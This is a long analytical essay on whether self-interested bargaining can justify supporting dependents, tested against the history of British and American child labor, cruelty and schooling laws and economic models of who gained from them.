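Everyone in the game is sometimes a passive recipient, and everyone does better if providers share with both active and passive recipients than if providers keep everything. Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky person who meets a passive recipient every time she is a provider. A rule that required sharing only with active recipients would mean she never had to share, but it would also leave her with nothing whenever she was passive herself. He calculates that sharing with everyone is still better for her if she is passive more than 29.29 percent of the time.

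That is a lot of dependence, but not an absurd amount. Someone who lives to eighty and depends on others for the first sixteen years and the last eight is dependent for 30 percent of her life. But the game assigns roles at random each period, whereas real people go through childhood first. A selfish forty-year-old has already received her childhood care, and nobody can take it back. If she considers only the forty years ahead, she will be dependent for eight of them, or 20 percent, and in the unlucky case she would prefer the narrower rule.

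The threshold also doesn't show whether self-interested providers would support people with profound lifelong disabilities. It depends on how often the *provider* is dependent, and it applies to a choice between sharing with everyone and sharing only with active recipients. As Eriksson points out, the hard case is a recipient who is inactive nearly all the time. Providers could adopt a rule of sharing with everyone except such recipients.

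### Why selfish bargainers would leave some people out

Eriksson objects that this selective rule would suit the providers best. They would produce just as much and divide it among fewer people. They would still help children, who will grow up, and people who are briefly ill, because the providers themselves were once in that position or soon may be. They might also insure themselves against accidents. But if they could identify the people who would never provide, they would have no selfish reason to include them.

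The same reasoning explains why hardly anyone loses protection just for being temporarily powerless. People are helpless while they sleep, as Van Schoelandt (2022) notes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, but very few societies suspend sleepers' rights, because sleepers can help or retaliate once they wake.

Vanderschraaf's system of penalties doesn't meet the objection, since selfish people would first have to agree to set it up. Suitable penalties could sustain almost any behavior. A rule that took away a worker's good standing for *helping* the two dependents would be stable too. Eriksson reports that Vanderschraaf claims only that rational, self-interested people *can* agree to share equally, not that they will. But if one of two possible agreements is better for every bargainer, it is hard to see why they would pick the other.

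Vanderschraaf could reply that his critics are adding the condition that only people who can and do contribute receive any benefits. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that the vulnerability objection presupposes this condition. His theory asks people to contribute only if they are able to. Eriksson likes this principle, which is close to Lister's distinction between people who can't reciprocate and people who won't, but she thinks it comes from a different kind of theory. Vanderschraaf himself criticizes Gauthier for giving bargainers property rights before the bargaining begins, when those rights ought to result from it. Excusing people who can't contribute looks like the same sort of assumption, since nothing in the bargainers' self-interest leads them to it.

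Another possibility is that everybody can contribute something. Eriksson considers several possible contributions, and returns to them in a Swedish essay, *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage", 2024). One is obeying the law. Selfish people would reward someone's obedience only if he could otherwise do real damage, so his share would depend on how well he could extort it. Another is affection. A dependent who had to make a provider feel loved in order to eat would risk going hungry whenever he was in a bad mood, and the provider's neighbors, who got none of the affection, would have no reason to help. Rehabilitation would enable some disabled people to contribute, but selfish people would fund it only when they expected to get back more than they spent.

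This leaves two practical reasons for selfish people to support someone who costs them more than he brings in. They may be unable to tell who he is, or it may cost too much to keep him out. The ten-worker example suggests that neither reason is trivial. Excluding the two dependents gains each able worker only 0.2 per period, so it stops being worthwhile if the checking costs him more than that. Mistakes matter even more. Let *e* be the chance that the group wrongly excludes any given able worker. He gains from exclusion only if he escapes this himself, and each mistake about someone else costs him a contributor, so his expected gain falls from 1.4 to

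$$1.4\,(1-e)^2$$

This is below 1.2 when *e* exceeds about 7 percent. An able worker who doesn't know whom the mistakes will hit would then rather help everyone.

Eriksson rejects both reasons as a general defense. Severe illness and disability are often easy to observe, and much public support goes specifically to vulnerable people, so a government could abolish those programs. This argument is convincing for people as disabled as Timothy, who was unlikely to be mistaken for a future taxpayer and whom the Rochester school district turned away with a single decision. It is less convincing for people with milder impairments, because others often misjudge their ability to work. The protection that ignorance gives also depends on who is judging. AI agents that could easily identify permanent dependents would have little need to support them as a precaution.

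### How an inclusive rule could arise anyway

Sugden agrees that the relationship between the able workers and the dependents isn't mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid starting with tacit agreements between pairs of people, such as two farmers who help each other with the harvest. No such agreement would arise between someone who could help and someone who couldn't. But he thinks the rule of mutual aid can extend beyond its origins, following Hume's observation that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". People used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute can easily come to take it to mean that everyone who isn't sick should contribute *if they can*. They may also feel that it would be inhumane to shut people out of vital insurance because, through no fault of their own, they can't meet its terms.

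Both explanations are believable, but neither describes the selfish agents of the model. An agent who calculated the value of every rule would notice that the new reading left him 0.2 worse off per period. The change is possible because people follow rules out of habit, without recalculating their value, or because they care about the people a strict reading would exclude.

Eriksson suggests a similar explanation based on evolution. Humans may have evolved a general tendency to share because it wasn't worth the attention to track who was permanently dependent and who was only temporarily ill or injured. She finds this more promising as an explanation of why people share than as a demonstration that selfish bargainers would agree to share. It is also compatible with her claim that modern states could easily tell these two groups apart, since a disposition can outlast the conditions that made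 it useful.

Once the inclusive rule is in place, it can acquire moral force, much as Hume thought the rules about debts did. In Sugden's version, this happens when people expect others to follow the rule and are worse off when somebody doesn't. In the ten-worker group, though, an able worker loses nothing when a colleague helps the other workers but not the dependents. If he disapproves, it must be out of sympathy with the dependents, so this part of the explanation also works only if people are not entirely selfish.

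People who believe others should contribute don't always excuse those who can't. How onlookers judge someone who doesn't give because he has nothing to give determines whether a reputation system protects dependents. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a population in which onlookers did not excuse inability. Agents had chances to give up 1 unit of payoff so that another agent gained 2. Their reputation score was 1 after giving and −1 after not giving, whatever the reason, and strategies with higher payoffs left more copies of themselves in the next generation. In some runs, Roberts prevented a tenth of the agents from ever giving.

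When the program assigned recipients at random, having some agents who couldn't give made cooperation more stable. Their presence probably kept it worthwhile to check reputations, in which case the others benefited from having them to refuse. When givers could choose whom to help, in runs where everyone could give, recipients had an average score of 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. An agent who couldn't give would have a score of −1 after its first turn, and choosy givers would pass it over whenever they found anyone better. Choice raised cooperation from about 52 to 96 percent of moves, so a reputation system can work very well for contributors while offering almost nothing to people who can't contribute. Roberts didn't test a rule that excused them, but Sugden's game suggests that such a rule could survive if the population already had it.

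Van Schoelandt distinguishes three objections, and how far all this damages Vanderschraaf's theory depends on which one it has to answer. The first is that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect vulnerable people. A single model in which it does so is enough to answer this. The second is that the protection is not guaranteed. Van Schoelandt concedes this and says that defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. The third is that protection is possible but improbable, which Van Schoelandt treats as a matter for further research into what makes inclusion more or less likely.

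Eriksson's argument is strongest as a claim about probability. She accepts that selfish people could sustain an inclusive rule but denies that they would have reason to choose it. The concession about guarantees is also more serious than it may sound. Critics want a theory on which a society that neglected disabled people would be acting unjustly, not a promise that no society will ever do so, which no theory could give. Vanderschraaf's theory permits rules that protect the vulnerable but does not require such rules.

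Van Schoelandt mentions, but sets aside, the further complaint that even if vulnerable people received every benefit, the others might owe those benefits only to one another. Giving Timothy standing through his mother had the same problem. In the ten-worker group, the able workers could together repeal the rule without consulting the two people it protects.

In these models, support for dependents can be stable among selfish agents who would not have chosen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* lists the emergence of a moral norm and its stability separately among the things game theory can help to explain, and the models explain stability much better than emergence. A law protecting disabled children might last for decades because everyone expects everyone else to comply and no official or taxpayer gains by being the first to stop. Its survival would then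 be weak evidence of why people adopted it. Better evidence comes from the years when such laws were new and supporters had to persuade people who were doing well without them.

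## How children gained legal protection

Britain's first law on child labor, the Chimney Sweepers Act of 1788, concerned "climbing boys", whom master sweeps sent up flues too narrow for a man. Some burned or suffocated there. In 1775 the surgeon Percivall Pott linked soot to a fatal cancer of the scrotum that sweeps developed after puberty. Jonas Hanway, a London merchant, campaigned for the boys for years but died before the Act passed. The Act set a minimum age of eight, required the parents' consent, and made masters promise suitable clothing, decent living conditions and a chance to go to church on Sundays. The House of Lords voted down a clause that would have made master sweeps obtain a license, according to English Local History's *Children and chimneys* (2024).

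The danger of the work does not explain why Parliament helped these boys in particular. Van Manen (2010), in *The Climbing Boy Campaigns in Britain, c. 1770-1840*, points out that miners and copper workers faced comparable hazards without getting similar help, and that most people at the time saw no need to regulate the sweeps' trade. Part of the reason may be that the boys were easy to see. Prosperous householders met climbing boys in their own parlors but never child miners, and the boys' work and sooty appearance reminded people of slavery. This fits Zagorac's view that people can pity anyone but act mostly for those near them.

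Sympathy for climbing boys led to laws long before it led to enforcement. Parliament raised the minimum age for sweeps' apprentices in 1834 and again in 1840, when it also forbade anyone under 21 to climb chimneys. Petitions about climbing boys rose from 31 to 117 between those two years. Master sweeps replied that customers thought children did the job better than the new cleaning machines, and in places where work was scarce, householders asked whether an unemployed boy was better off than one in a chimney. UK Parliament's *Children and chimneys* recounts that sweeps largely ignored the laws until 1875, when Parliament required them to have licenses and told the police to enforce the rules. The Lords had rejected licensing in 1788.

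### The apprentices of 1802

The next law tests the leverage account better because it protected children who often had no parents to speak for them. The Elizabethan poor law of 1601 required each parish to find apprenticeships for its orphans and destitute children. By 1800 about 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills, many of them orphans and often very far from home, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*.

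Parish officers had a financial reason to get rid of the children in their care. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) reports that some parishes paid a master £5 to take a child. In 1801 a court sentenced a man named Jouvaux to a year's hard labor for overworking and beating apprentices at his embroidery business, where sixteen of them shared two beds. The judge also blamed the parish, saying it was a crime to send out "these children, who have no friend to see justice done" to be deformed or made ill by their work.

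In 1802 Sir Robert Peel, a member of Parliament, introduced the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act. His own mills had at one time employed nearly a thousand child apprentices. The Act limited apprentices to twelve hours of work a day, phased out their night work, and required employers to give them clothes, religious instruction and some schooling. No more than two could share a bed. The bill met little opposition. Peel said he knew his own factories were badly managed and that he had no time to put them in order himself.

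Parliament protected orphans before it protected the "free" children who lived at home, whose hours it did not limit until 1819. If children depended on their parents to win protection for them, we would expect orphans to have been protected last. But two explanations could account for this order without supposing that Parliament cared about orphans.

One motive for protecting children was fear of disease. In 1784 a fever broke out at the Radcliffe cotton works, near Manchester. Local doctors led by Thomas Percival could not find its origin, but concluded that crowding, foul air and long hours had helped it spread. In 1796 they warned that mill workers carried infection to their families and neighborhoods. Percival's colleague John Ferriar appealed openly to self-interest, arguing that rich people's safety was "intimately connected with the welfare of the poor". A child with typhus had a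 kind of leverage because she could seriously harm others by infecting them, though she could not choose when to use it. This leverage did not necessarily give others a reason to treat her well, because isolating her might have protected them just as effectively.

The text of the law, which Education in the UK's *Factory Act 1802* (2016) reproduces, allows a rough test of this explanation. Fever could spread to any worker, so a Parliament worried only about fever should have protected apprentices and other workers alike. Some clauses did protect both groups. Every mill with at least three apprentices or twenty other workers had to whitewash its rooms twice a year and let in fresh air, and official visitors could make the owner call a doctor if an infectious disease appeared. But the limits on hours covered only apprentices, even though the Manchester doctors had blamed overwork for making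 the fever worse. When a member proposed extending the bill to all factory workers, opponents replied that it concerned the education of apprentices and should not apply to free laborers.

The parish's legal duty explains these limits better. Public authorities had brought up the apprentices and chosen their masters, which is why Hutchins and Harrison regard the Act as an extension of the poor law rather than a true factory act. This duty gave the children no leverage, because they could do nothing to enforce it. Ratepayers' self-interest favored disposing of the poor cheaply, and rules that made apprentices less profitable to mill owners would, if anything, have made the children harder to place.

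Another reason to protect children was their future work. Percival's group argued that rest was essential to their "future capacity for labour", and that overwork would reduce the total amount of labor the next generation could do. This gives employers and taxpayers a selfish reason to protect a healthy ten-year-old, but not a child who would never be able to work, and the Act did not help such children.

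The Act is therefore strong evidence against the claim that children need parents with leverage to win legal protection, but weaker evidence against the claim that parents help. Apprentices may have needed a law first because masters treated them worst, and children who went home at night may still have been safer in practice. Percival and Peel also acted as proxies by using their influence for children who were not their own, though their reasons for doing so remain unexplained.

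Enforcement was poor. Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, explains that magistrates in many counties appointed visitors, but they appointed fewer over time, and the visitors rarely reported. Mill owners increasingly failed to register, and Peel was one of the few who continued. Steam engines also allowed manufacturers to build in towns, where they could hire free children, whose hours the Act did not limit. Innes thinks the Act still mattered, because later reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and only had to decide how far to go. This history fits Sugden's suggestion that rules can outgrow their origins.

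### Who wanted the Factory Act of 1833?

Free children had parents, and Parliament was slower to interfere with a father's authority than with a parish officer's. Many families also relied on their children's wages. Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mill in Scotland, proposed a much stronger law in 1815. It would have kept children under ten out of all large textile mills, limited everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day, and created paid inspectors. Owen had already called a meeting of manufacturers in Glasgow, who applauded his plan to ask the government to remove the duties on cotton but rejected his plan for shorter hours.

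His opponents argued that Parliament should not manage factories, that regulation would drive the trade abroad and that children would starve without their wages. One pamphlet warned that more free time would make the lower orders more immoral. Some doctors were so evasive about the effects of long hours that Hutchins and Harrison suspected manufacturers had bribed them. The law Parliament passed in 1819 covered only cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine and allowed anyone under sixteen to work up to twelve hours a day. It again left enforcement to unpaid magistrates.

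In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire Tory and opponent of slavery, began writing letters to newspapers about "Yorkshire slavery" in the woollen mills. Factory workers formed committees to demand a ten-hour day. In April 1832 more than twelve thousand people attended a rally at York, many having walked through the night in the rain, and in July 1833 at least a hundred thousand gathered near Bradford. Michael Sadler led the campaign in Parliament until he lost an election and Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, replaced him.

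This movement's leverage belonged to adults, who also wanted shorter hours for themselves. Adults and children worked the same machines, so limiting children's hours would in practice have shortened everyone's day. Edward Tufnell, who collected evidence for a government commission in 1833, wrote that cruelty to children was the public argument for the ten-hour bill. But he said that none of the witnesses who supported the bill before him did so for that reason, and that "motives of humanity have not the smallest weight". Tufnell was not a neutral source, and he judged the movement from an unrepresentative sample of its members, because the workers' committees distrusted his commission and had decided to refuse it evidence. However, the *Manchester and Salford Advertiser*, which supported the campaign, said that Sadler had confined his bill to the young to avoid objections to regulating free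 adults.

Even if Tufnell was right about the workers, their tactic made sense only because other people cared about children. Tens of thousands of organized adults could not get Parliament to limit their own hours, so they used people's sympathy for children. In the proxy explanation, the weak usually depend on the strong, but here the adults also depended on the children.

The Factory Act of 1833 did not give the campaign what it wanted. Sadler's bill had proposed a 58-hour week for everyone under eighteen. Once fully in force, the Act limited children under thirteen to 48 hours, but it allowed 69 hours for those between thirteen and seventeen and set no limit for adults. Employers could hire two sets of young children to keep adults at work all day, and the campaigners were furious. Popular pressure made the government act, and one minister, Poulett Thompson, called the measure "an evil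 forced upon the Government". But that pressure does not explain why the youngest workers received the most protection. They received it because they could not bargain for themselves. The commission had reasoned that children needed a law because they were not "free agents".

Young children probably gained protection partly because it was the easiest concession available, since it calmed the public without shortening adults' working day. But it would not have calmed the public if people had not cared about the children.

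The Act also created the first factory inspectors. Earlier laws had relied partly on informers, but workers who informed risked losing their jobs, and many had another reason to keep quiet because they employed children themselves. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of the workers under eighteen, and some of these employers were the children's parents. Larger manufacturers supported inspection, partly to hold their competitors to the same hours. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that only four inspectors covered 4,000 mills, so evasion remained common. The Act required two hours of schooling a day for the younger children but provided no money for it.

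Records of campaigns like this one are better evidence of what campaigners thought would persuade others than of their own motives. In the 1788 campaign, David Porter, a master sweep, drafted proposals with a committee of gentlemen, but he and the committee petitioned Parliament separately so that he could speak for the trade and they could appear as independent advisers. Ferriar may have written about the safety of the rich because he feared fever himself, or because he cared about the children and thought his readers didn't.

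People's sacrifices are somewhat better evidence of their motives. Ashley's biographer says that he gave up leisure, friends and a promising career to lead the factory campaign, which is hard to explain by material self-interest. He may still have wanted admiration, or believed he was obeying God's commands. Historians can show from the records that some people made large sacrifices for children who could give them nothing in return, but can seldom tell whether those people acted from compassion, conscience or pride.

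### Mines and compulsory schooling

In 1842 a royal commission published drawings of half-naked women and children dragging coal through narrow tunnels. Ashley used its report to propose excluding all women and girls, and boys under thirteen, from underground work. Lord Londonderry, a major coal owner, led the resistance in the House of Lords, arguing that some pits could not operate without young boys. Parliament passed a Mines Act that excluded women and girls but lowered the proposed age limit for boys to ten. Much of the public outrage concerned sexual decency, and many of the women lost wages they needed, so the Act is weaker evidence of concern for the workers' own interests than it first appears.

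Parliament did not legislate for a proper system of coal mine inspectors until 1850. The 1851 census still recorded more than 24,000 boys under fifteen working in coal mining, most of them legally. UK Parliament's *Key dates* gives 1860 as the year the age limit rose to twelve.

Compulsory schooling protected children better than age limits alone, because a teacher could notice an absent pupil more easily than an inspector could find a child working in a mill. An act of 1844 had already limited young factory children to six and a half hours of work a day and required three hours of school. In 1880 Parliament made school attendance compulsory up to the age of ten throughout England and Wales.

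As Acemoglu and Robinson argue, fathers' votes probably helped to expand schooling. But they do not fully explain compulsion, since local officials prosecuted parents who kept their children at home or at work, and many parents had to pay school fees until 1891. Another explanation is that boys in school would soon be able to vote. Robert Lowe, a politician who had fought the 1867 extension of the vote, concluded after losing that someone must persuade "our future masters" to learn their letters. He meant the new working-class electorate, which those boys would join. This is a selfish reason to educate future voters, but it does not explain the limits on children's mill hours in 1802 and 1833, when hardly any of the children working there could expect ever to vote.

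### The American campaign and the Dagenhart family

The 1900 US census counted about 1.75 million workers aged ten to fifteen, more than one in six children of that age. Most of them worked on farms. Reformers founded the National Child Labor Committee in 1904 to campaign for state child labor laws, and later for a federal one. Lewis Hine visited mills, mines and canneries for the Committee, sometimes under a false identity, and photographed small children beside large machines. Southern textile manufacturers were among the most determined opponents. They said that mill work rescued families from rural poverty, and that northern competitors wanted to take away the South's advantage in cheap labor.

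Congress passed the Keating-Owen Act in 1916. It banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under fourteen or made those aged fourteen and fifteen work more than eight hours a day. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked with him in a North Carolina cotton mill, sued to stop the law from taking effect there. A mill owners' organization arranged and paid for the case. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress could not use its power over interstate trade to control how factories made their goods.

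A father went to court against a law meant to protect his children. He wanted their wages, and may have sincerely thought they were better off earning them. Years later, his son Reuben told a journalist that he regretted his lack of education. Parents can represent their children powerfully, but they bargain for what they themselves want, and the children had no separate say in the case.

Congress then imposed a 10 percent tax on the profits of companies that broke similar rules, and the Court struck that down too, in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would let it regulate the work of everyone under eighteen. Manufacturers, farm groups and many Catholic leaders opposed it. Some of them warned that federal officials would come between parents and children and even forbid household chores. Only 28 states ratified the amendment, and it needed 36.

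The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 finally established a lasting federal minimum working age of sixteen for most jobs, eighteen for hazardous ones and fourteen for some lighter work. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1941 and overruled *Hammer*. By then, state laws and economic change had already removed many children from factories, and in the Depression unions and unemployed adults had an interest in removing the rest. The Act largely exempted farm work outside school hours, so children had the least protection in the industry where child labor was most common. It remains the basis of federal child labor law, although several states have recently loosened their own rules.

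### Cruelty laws and the "priceless" child

Labor laws affect wages and profits, so people other than the children may gain from them. Laws against cruelty at home are better evidence of motive because hardly anyone else gains. In New York in 1874, a charity worker named Etta Wheeler heard about Mary Ellen Wilson, a girl of about ten whose guardian beat her and kept her indoors. Wheeler could not get the authorities to act, so she turned to Henry Bergh, who had founded a society to protect animals. His lawyer persuaded a judge to have the girl brought to court. The guardian went to prison, and Bergh and his allies founded the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. Mary Ellen's father was dead and her mother had given her up, so a stranger acted for her in place of a parent.

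Reformers in Liverpool and London copied the society in the 1880s. Benjamin Waugh, a Congregational minister, then led a campaign for the British act of 1889, which made cruelty to children a specific crime and let courts remove them from parents convicted of it. Opponents objected to the state entering the home. Parliament had already outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups gain protection in order of their power. Owners had an interest in their cattle's health, but the law could also punish those owners.

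Here too, concern for children was mixed with other motives. Middle-class reformers often feared that neglected children would grow up to be criminals, and some judged poor families harshly for being poor. The 1889 act also left parents free to hit their children within reason. Still, a law that takes a child away from abusive parents costs public money and angers adults who can vote, while the child can offer legislators nothing until much later.

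In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer argued that between about 1870 and 1930 Americans stopped valuing children for their work and came to regard them as economically useless but emotionally "priceless". Adoption is one example. In the 1870s, families who took in a child often wanted one old enough to work, and unmarried mothers paid "baby farmers" about ten dollars to take unwanted infants. By the 1930s, couples were paying a thousand dollars or more for a baby. When a child died in an accident, nineteenth-century judges usually based the parents' compensation on the child's lost wages. Later courts had to find ways to compensate parents for children who would have cost more than they earned.

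Children's treatment improved as they stopped bringing in wages, the opposite of what we would expect if a group's treatment depended on what it contributed. The timing does not prove that new feelings caused the change, since rising adult incomes and smaller families made it easier to do without children's wages, and a parent who no longer needs a son's earnings can more easily find child labor shocking. Zelizer herself thought that economic explanations were incomplete rather than false. Being precious to adults is also different from being included morally, since the people who sold babies treated them as goods, even though the couples who bought them may have loved them.

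### From protection to rights

Bans on corporal punishment restrict what parents and teachers may do. In 1979, Sweden became the first country to forbid all physical punishment of children, including by their parents, and more than sixty countries have since followed. Two Scottish mothers challenged corporal punishment in their sons' schools at the European Court of Human Rights and won in 1982. The court based its decision on the parents' right to have schools respect their convictions, and rejected the claim that the schools had subjected the boys to degrading treatment. The children therefore gained protection through their mothers' right. In 1986, the House of Commons voted by 231 to 230 to end corporal punishment in state schools.

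In 1989 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which recognizes that children have rights of their own. Governments must make a child's best interests "a primary consideration", protect children from economic exploitation, and give weight to the views of any child old enough to form them. These rights go beyond the sympathy that helped the climbing boys, but they do not include the vote. A committee of experts reviews each country's record and can criticize a government but cannot compel it to act. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the treaty. Governments may join to protect their reputation, since ratifying requires little of them and refusing attracts attention, so near-universal membership is poor evidence of how much they are willing to spend on children.

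Child labor figures are a better measure of what governments have achieved. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimate that nearly 138 million children were in child labor in 2024, about 54 million of them in work likely to harm their health, safety or development. Nearly all of the 138 million live in countries that have ratified the Convention. UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025) reports that the total had fallen by more than 20 million since 2020 and by almost half since 2000, but that the world missed its target of ending child labor by 2025. The estimates come from national surveys that represent 60 percent of the world's children, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *Summary child labour global estimates 2024 trends and road forward*.

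## Economic tests of who gained from child labor laws

Adults who competed with children for work stood to earn more once the law removed children from the workforce. If this gain was large enough, child labor laws could have resulted from a dispute among adults over wages, with little influence from compassion. Doepke and Zilibotti (2005), in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, built a mathematical model of such a dispute, in which adults support or oppose a ban according to how it would affect their own families.

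### Other people's children

Adults in the model are either skilled or unskilled. Working children do unskilled jobs, which lowers the wages of unskilled adults and raises those of skilled adults, who produce more when unskilled help is plentiful. Skilled adults therefore oppose a ban. Unskilled adults have to weigh higher wages against losing their own children's earnings.

Suppose a father earns 100 a week and a ban would raise his wage by 20 percent, to 120. If his children bring in 15, the family's income rises from 115 to 120. If they bring in 30, it falls from 130 to 120. The family breaks even when the children earn 20 out of a total of 120, or one sixth. In general, if a ban raises adult wages by a proportion *g*, a family gains only if its children earn a share of its income below

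$$\frac{g}{1+g}$$

Doepke and Zilibotti estimate that children earned about a quarter of family income in large British families with working children in the early industrial period. A ban on child labor would have had to raise adult wages by a third to replace the income those families lost.

How much wages rise depends on how many children a ban removes. Doepke and Zilibotti (2007), in *A Static Version of "The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation"*, give a simpler model that makes this easy to calculate. Let *c* be the amount of work that the children of one working family do, relative to one adult. Let *s* be the share of unskilled families whose children go to school instead, and α the share of output that goes to skilled workers. A ban then multiplies the unskilled wage by

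$$\bigl(1+(1-s)c\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

Families with working children get the same raise, but they start with an income of (1 + *c*) times the adult wage and lose the *c* portion. The table shows the results for invented values, with *c* = 0.3 and α = 0.5.

| Unskilled families with children in school | Change in income for those families | Change in income for families with working children |
|---|---|---|
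| None | – | −12% |
| 25% | +11% | −15% |
| 50% | +7% | −18% |
| 75% | +4% | −20% |
| 90% | +1.5% | −22% |

When every unskilled family sends its children to work, a ban makes all of them poorer, because wages rise by less than the children used to earn. An unskilled adult gains only when other people's children stop working. The model therefore predicts that the working class will split over a ban, and it did. Roland Dagenhart sued to keep his sons in the mill. Doepke and Zilibotti cite the historian Hugh Cunningham's finding that workers were the most persistent defenders of child labor in Lancashire, to the embarrassment of their union leaders.

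The table also shows a weakness in the explanation. As more families send their children to school, support for a ban grows, but each supporter gains less from it. When nine in ten families would benefit, they would gain only 1.5 percent. A gain that small may be enough to decide how someone votes, but it does little to explain why anyone would spend years campaigning.

### How a ban can create its own supporters

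In the full model, couples choose their family size when they are young and cannot change it later. If child labor is legal, an unskilled couple may do best to have many children and send them all to work. They then oppose a ban because they would lose a lot from it. If child labor is illegal, couples have fewer children and send them to school. They then defend the ban because repeal would let them put only a few children to work, while other families' children would drive down the couple's own wages.

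Two countries with the same technology can therefore settle into opposite outcomes, both of them stable. Doepke and Zilibotti give a numerical example in which couples have either two children or six. When they recalculated it with families of equal size, they found no conditions under which both outcomes were stable.

A country can move from one outcome to the other if new technology raises the pay of skilled workers. Schooling becomes a better investment, and some young unskilled couples start having small families. Older couples still depend on their working children, so the law doesn't change at first. In the simulation, a majority forms and passes a ban about twelve years after young couples change their behavior.

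British history fits this story loosely. Skilled workers earned about 2.5 times as much as unskilled workers around 1820. This ratio rose until 1850 and returned to its 1820 level by 1910, although other wage estimates show a smaller rise. Birth rates peaked around 1820 and fell much faster after 1880. Parliament regulated textile mills in 1833 and most other industries in the 1860s and 1870s. The later laws came at about the time the model predicts, but the 1833 Act came too early, when the pay ratio was still rising, most families were still large and few workers could vote. Doepke and Zilibotti reply that unions could also use strikes and public campaigns, but they accept that humanitarian groups were a major force behind the first laws and that unions became the main supporters only in the second half of the century. That seems right, so their model mainly explains how protection spread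 after it had begun.

The American evidence has a similar limitation. Eight states set a minimum working age of fourteen before 1900, and another fourteen states did so only after 1910. The two groups had almost the same birth rate in 1860, but by 1890 the rate was a sixth lower in the early group, as the model predicts. However, most of the late states were southern and differed from Massachusetts or New York in many other ways. Doepke and Zilibotti also compared 125 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found more child labor where birth rates were higher, after allowing for income and the size of the farm sector. They present this only as a correlation, since child labor may encourage large families.

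The theory may also make existing bans look more secure than they are. American families have been small for generations, yet the Economic Policy Institute's *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* (2026) reports that state legislators were still loosening child labor rules that year.

### Farms and foreign boycotts

Children don't compete with adults in every kind of work. On a family farm, adults may plow while children weed and look after small animals, and each makes the other more productive. Unskilled adults have no wage motive for banning this kind of child labor, and Doepke and Zilibotti note that almost all the early laws in Europe and the United States exempted farming. The exemption is good evidence that third parties gained from the laws, because children got the least protection where other people had the least to gain from it. The evidence isn't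 conclusive, since farmers were also a powerful lobby and inspectors could hardly visit every farm.

Doepke and Zilibotti (2009), in *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?*, use the same difference between factories and farms to argue that boycotts of goods made by children can weaken support for a national ban on child labor. In their example, adults and children in a poor country do the same jobs in export factories until foreign customers refuse to buy anything that children have made. The children then move to farm work, where they do the light tasks and adults do the heavy ones. Unskilled adults now earn higher wages and no longer compete with children, so they have less reason to want a ban. A ban could even reduce their wages, because some adults would have to take over the light farm work.

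In their simulation, about 45 percent of unskilled parents send their children to school at the start. As the export industry grows and needs more skilled workers, the share passes 50 percent in the fifth period, and these parents vote for a ban. If a boycott begins in the second period, child labor falls immediately and adult wages rise, but a majority for a ban never forms, and more than a tenth of children are still working at the end.

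Each period lasts about a generation, so the model compares policies over more than a century while assuming that little else changes. It also assumes that unskilled workers decide child labor policy. Doepke and Zilibotti accept that foreign pressure might help in countries where business interests block a ban that most workers want. They leave humanitarian motives out of the model, so it cannot show what would happen if a boycott changed local people's opinion of child labor.

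Some foreign pressure has the opposite effect in the model. When Doepke and Zilibotti simulated a penalty equivalent to a 20 percent tax on child labor both in factories and on farms, the ban came two periods earlier. But such a penalty would be hard to impose through trade, because family farms often sell nothing abroad.

The boycott argument is more convincing as a warning that third parties may gain than as a forecast for any particular country. Workers who support a ban only because it raises their wages will lose interest if something else raises their wages first, even if the children are no better off.

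### Employers who wanted schooled workers

Some employers may also have gained. *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), by the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav, argues that as industry came to depend on skilled labor, factory owners had a selfish reason to support public schooling for workers' children. The paper tests this using House of Commons votes on the Education Act of 1902, which expanded state secondary schooling. Members from counties with more employment in skill-intensive industries were more likely to vote for the act.

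Employers had a less clear interest in banning child labor than in schooling. Doepke and Zilibotti added factory owners to their 2005 model and found that a ban always hurts them at first, because they lose cheap workers. If demand for skill grows moderately, owners also do worse in the long run, because families have fewer children, which shrinks the workforce. Owners gain in the long run only if demand for skill grows so much that all families would eventually have schooled their children without a ban. Doepke and Zilibotti found little sign that employers campaigned for child labor laws, but suggest that those who needed educated workers may have resisted the laws less.

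Like Thomas Percival's appeal to children's future labor, this motive does not extend to a child who will never be employable.

### Whether the laws kept children out of work

The history of how children gained protection is evidence against the strong leverage account only if someone had to give something up to protect them. If children were already leaving the mills for other reasons, legislators may have banned only what employers no longer wanted.

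Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) came close to this conclusion. Factory inspectors counted 56,000 children under thirteen in British textile factories in 1835 and only 33,000 in 1838, a fall from 15.9 to 7.9 percent of the workforce. Inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act only after the first count, so the Act probably did reduce the number of children at first. But Nardinelli argued that the decline had started decades earlier and that the Acts had little lasting effect on child labor as a whole. He stressed technological changes such as the move from water to steam power. In 1835, children made up a much larger share of the workforce in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones.

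In *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, Galbi (1994) agrees that children's share of the workforce fell before effective legislation, but gives a different reason. The first mills relied on children because adults who had never worked in a factory were not very productive there. As the industry grew, more adults had factory experience, so mills relied less on children.

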